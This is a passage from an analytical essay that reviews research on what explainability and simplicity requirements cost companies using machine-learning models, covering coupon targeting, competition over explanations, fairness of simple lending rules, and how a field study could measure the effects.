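*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) estimates the cost in dollars of a much stricter kind of simplicity. A company has to choose which customers get a discount coupon, using a policy that a sales assistant could state in full in one spoken sentence. The sentence joins a few yes-or-no conditions, normally at most five, with "and", "or" or "either but not both". It must state the actual policy, not approximate a black-box model.

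The data come from a 2003 experiment in which an American electronics and appliance store sent a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. Because the mailing was random, Zhang can estimate what any other policy would have earned. For example, to evaluate a policy of sending coupons only to people who shop at Christmas, Zhang can average the profit across the Christmas shoppers who got a coupon and the other customers who did not.

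Finding the best sentence is hard even when sentences are short, because fifty variables with three possible conditions each can form 243 million sentences of three conditions. Zhang's algorithm therefore starts with the most profitable single condition, adds the best second one, and so on. This takes only about 5,400 attempts, but it may miss the best sentence.

The resulting policy sends a coupon to people who bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years and did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. On customers held back from training, it earned $2.80 per person, compared with $3.03 for a neural network and $2.42 for sending everyone a coupon. Zhang calls the difference of 23 cents, or 7.5 percent, between the policy and the neural network the "cost of explanation".

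This difference could easily be due to chance, because the standard errors of the two profit figures are 27 and 24 cents. The sentence earned slightly more than two of the other machine-learning methods. Zhang also chose the neural network as the benchmark because it had earned the most on the test customers, which probably overstates its profit a little. Yet the two policies chose mostly different people. Each picked about 18 percent of customers, but only about a third of those chosen by the sentence were also chosen by the network.

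Zhang also tried training a network first and then looking for the sentence that came closest to matching its profits. That sentence earned only $2.59. In theory, a sentence found this way can't beat one chosen directly for profit, because it inherits the network's mistakes. In this test it was also at a disadvantage because each step used only half of the training data. A company that wants a readable policy should probably build one from the start.

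The legal part of the paper is less convincing. Zhang writes that the GDPR obliges companies to "fully explain" their algorithmic decisions, and quotes the explanation in Recital 71 and the binding duty to provide meaningful information without distinguishing between them. Zhang acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what the right requires, and chose single-sentence policies as the most likely to satisfy a regulator. But the CJEU suggested in CK's case that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, and a company can give one for a neural network. A $10 coupon also probably doesn't affect anyone seriously enough for the rules on solely automated decisions to apply.

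Zhang then compares the cost of explanation with the risk of a fine. At 23 cents per customer, explanation would cost a company with 10 million customers $2.3 million for the month of the promotion. A $20 million fine with a 10 percent chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $2 million, so a company that cares only about money would keep the network and risk the fine. By the same arithmetic, it would switch if the chance of a fine were above 11.5 percent. If it ran such a promotion every month, it would lose $27.6 million a year by switching, so it would keep the network even if it were certain to be fined $20 million once a year.

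### When full explanations start a price war

The first two studies look at one company at a time. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, consider two that compete for the same customers. Each customer buys from the company that offers the greater benefit:

benefit = taste for quality × quality − price − t × (1 − ξ) × distance

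The last part is about explanations. Customers prefer different kinds of explanation, and the distance measures how far the kind a company offers is from a customer's ideal. The number t measures how much customers mind a bad match. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When ξ is 1, every customer is satisfied, whatever kind of explanation they prefer.

Suppose there are 1,000 customers, t is €100, and the companies offer equal quality but opposite kinds of explanation. Each spends €5,000 on quality, and serving a customer costs nothing. In this case the model implies that both charge t × (1 − ξ) and get half of the customers:

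| Level of explanation | Price | Revenue of each company | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | €50,000 | €45,000 |
| 0.5 | €50 | €25,000 | €20,000 |
| 0.9 | €10 | €5,000 | €0 |
| 1 | €0 | €0 | −€5,000 |

When explanations are poor, a company can charge high prices because many of its customers would find its competitor's explanations even less helpful. Better explanations make the two companies more alike, so a small price cut attracts more of the competitor's customers, and both companies keep cutting. If the law requires complete explanations, neither company can recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market and customers have nothing to buy.

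This result depends on explanations being the only thing that distinguishes two equally good companies. Real lenders also differ in their branches, apps, speed and reputation, and complete explanations would not erase those differences. In the model, if customers care little about explanations, the companies avoid a price war by offering different levels of quality, so requiring full explanations is harmless.

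The title therefore suggests a stronger case against regulation than the results support. Mohammadi and colleagues find that making explanations compulsory is generally at least as good for society as letting companies opt out, provided the regulator sets the right level of explanation. In the example, customers and companies together do best at a level of 0.9, just below the point where companies start to lose money. This is a reason to require slightly less than complete explanations, as most laws in force already do.

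The study also doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by using simple models, because Mohammadi and colleagues, citing Rudin, assume that companies can explain more without predicting less well. They use loan refusals as an illustration, but every customer in their model buys something and nobody is refused, so it leaves out the people who most need an explanation.

### What a short rule hides

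Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a rule can make it less fair as well as less accurate, although people often hope that simple rules will be fairer because anyone can check them. Simplifying here means putting people who differ into one group and giving them all the group's average score, as a short decision tree or a model that ignores some inputs does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that one part of the population is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have good records, though they are just as good as anyone else with the same record.

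One of their examples can be retold with loans. A lender has 2,000 applicants, half from a rich district and half from a poor one, and money for 500 loans. Applicants with both a long credit history and a steady income will repay, and nearly all others will default. In the rich district, 720 people have both, 180 have a long history but no steady income, and 100 lack a long history. In the poor district, the numbers are 20, 80 and 900. The lender picks at random among applicants who rank equally.

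| Rule | Loans repaid | Loans to the poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 370 | 50 |
| Long history, but poor-district applicants with both go first | 373 | 59 |
| Long history, rich district first | 400 | 0 |
| Both history and income | 500 | 14 |

The simple rule in the first row uses only credit history. The second row is better on both measures because the lender picks out 20 good borrowers whom the simple rule grouped with worse ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule of the type they define can be improved in this way. Agarwal later used the same framework to study models that give yes-or-no answers.

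The third row illustrates their other theorem. A lender that knows both facts about everyone gains nothing from knowing the district. But if it sees only the credit history, it will notice that 80 percent of applicants with a long history repay in the rich district, compared with 20 percent in the poor one. Simplifying the rule therefore gives the lender a financial reason to discriminate against the poor district, including the 20 people there who would certainly have repaid.

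There is some evidence that employers react this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American laws that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer ask about records used race to guess who had one.

The example also shows that the first theorem guarantees little. The most accurate rule, in the last row, gives the poor district only 14 loans, far fewer than the simple rule does. So a lender that replaces a simple model with the most accurate one may well make its lending less equal. The rule that improves both outcomes treats the two districts differently, and if the groups were defined by race or sex, American lenders could not lawfully use it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups might be defined by a trait such as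 geography or schooling, which selective institutions already take into account.

The improvement can also be tiny. Here it is three more loans repaid and nine more for the poor district. The theorems don't cover every readable model. An additive model like the one for pneumonia patients doesn't have to group different people together and give them the average score, so it can be readable without being simple in this sense.

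### A duty to explain and a duty to be simple

The four studies restrict different things and measure the damage in different units:

| Study | Restriction | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and colleagues | A linear formula with five variables | Error in predicting repayment, and gaps in approval | Error of 0.110 instead of 0.093 if the lender chooses the formula |
| Zhang | A policy of one sentence | Profit per customer | 23 cents, possibly due to chance |
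| Mohammadi and colleagues | A required level of explanation, with any model | Companies' profits plus customers' benefits | None in some markets, collapse in others |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | Rules that give different people the same score | Quality of the people chosen, and the disadvantaged group's share | Always some, of unknown size |

Adding these losses together or converting one into another would be a mistake. A less accurate model may cost a lender almost nothing if its extra mistakes are on small loans, and a great deal if they are on large ones. Profit can also rise while fairness falls, as happened when the lender in the example put the rich district first.

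More importantly, the studies mostly measure the effects of a requirement to use simple models, which the laws discussed so far do not impose. Blattner and colleagues, Zhang, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan examine what happens when a company has to use a simple model or chooses to. Mohammadi and colleagues keep the model unchanged and examine what happens when the company has to explain everything. American and European lenders can both use boosted trees if they can explain their decisions well enough.

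A duty to explain should cost a company no more than a duty to use a simple model, as long as a simple model satisfies both. If the store in Zhang's study could explain its neural network for 5 cents per customer, it would lose 5 cents instead of 23. It would switch to the simple model only if explaining the network cost more than 23 cents. Zhang's figure is therefore better read as the most the right could cost this store than as an estimate of what it does cost. That limit covers only the store's profits, not any losses to the people it makes decisions about.

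Blattner and colleagues' results support requiring lenders to explain their models rather than requiring the models to be simple. The regulator in their study did best by letting the lender keep a complex model and demanding information about the part that worried it. Rudin's proposed ban on some black-box models is closer to a simplicity requirement, but it would apply only where a simpler model is no less accurate.

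### What a field study would have to observe

None of the four studies observes a company responding to a law. To measure how a right to explanation affects accuracy, researchers would need to know which models a company considered as well as which one it chose. A bank that uses a scorecard may have rejected a more accurate model because the bank could not explain it, or may never have found a more accurate one. The bank's test results for the rejected models, on the same applicants, would help researchers distinguish these cases.

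The researchers would also need a comparison with models that the law doesn't affect, such as those a bank uses to forecast its total losses. They could also compare models for consumer loans with models for company loans, which the EU's new right to an explanation of consumer credit assessments doesn't cover. Suppose that over the next two years the AUC of a group of banks' consumer models falls from 0.80 to 0.79, while that of their company models rises from 0.75 to 0.76. If the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the new right has caused the consumer models to rank about two fewer pairs in every hundred correctly. Comparing countries that apply the rules at different times would be a useful check.

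Repayment records cover only approved applicants, so a bank might also have to approve a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse and see how many default. This would be expensive, so researchers might have to rely on people who were refused by one lender and borrowed from another. They are unlikely to be typical, however.

Finally, the study would have to track decisions as well as models. A bank might respond to the right by handing difficult cases to loan officers, or by no longer lending to people whose applications are hard to explain, and its model could still look as accurate as before. To judge whether the right's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, researchers would also need to count how many people used an explanation to correct a mistake, overturn a refusal or qualify the next time they applied.
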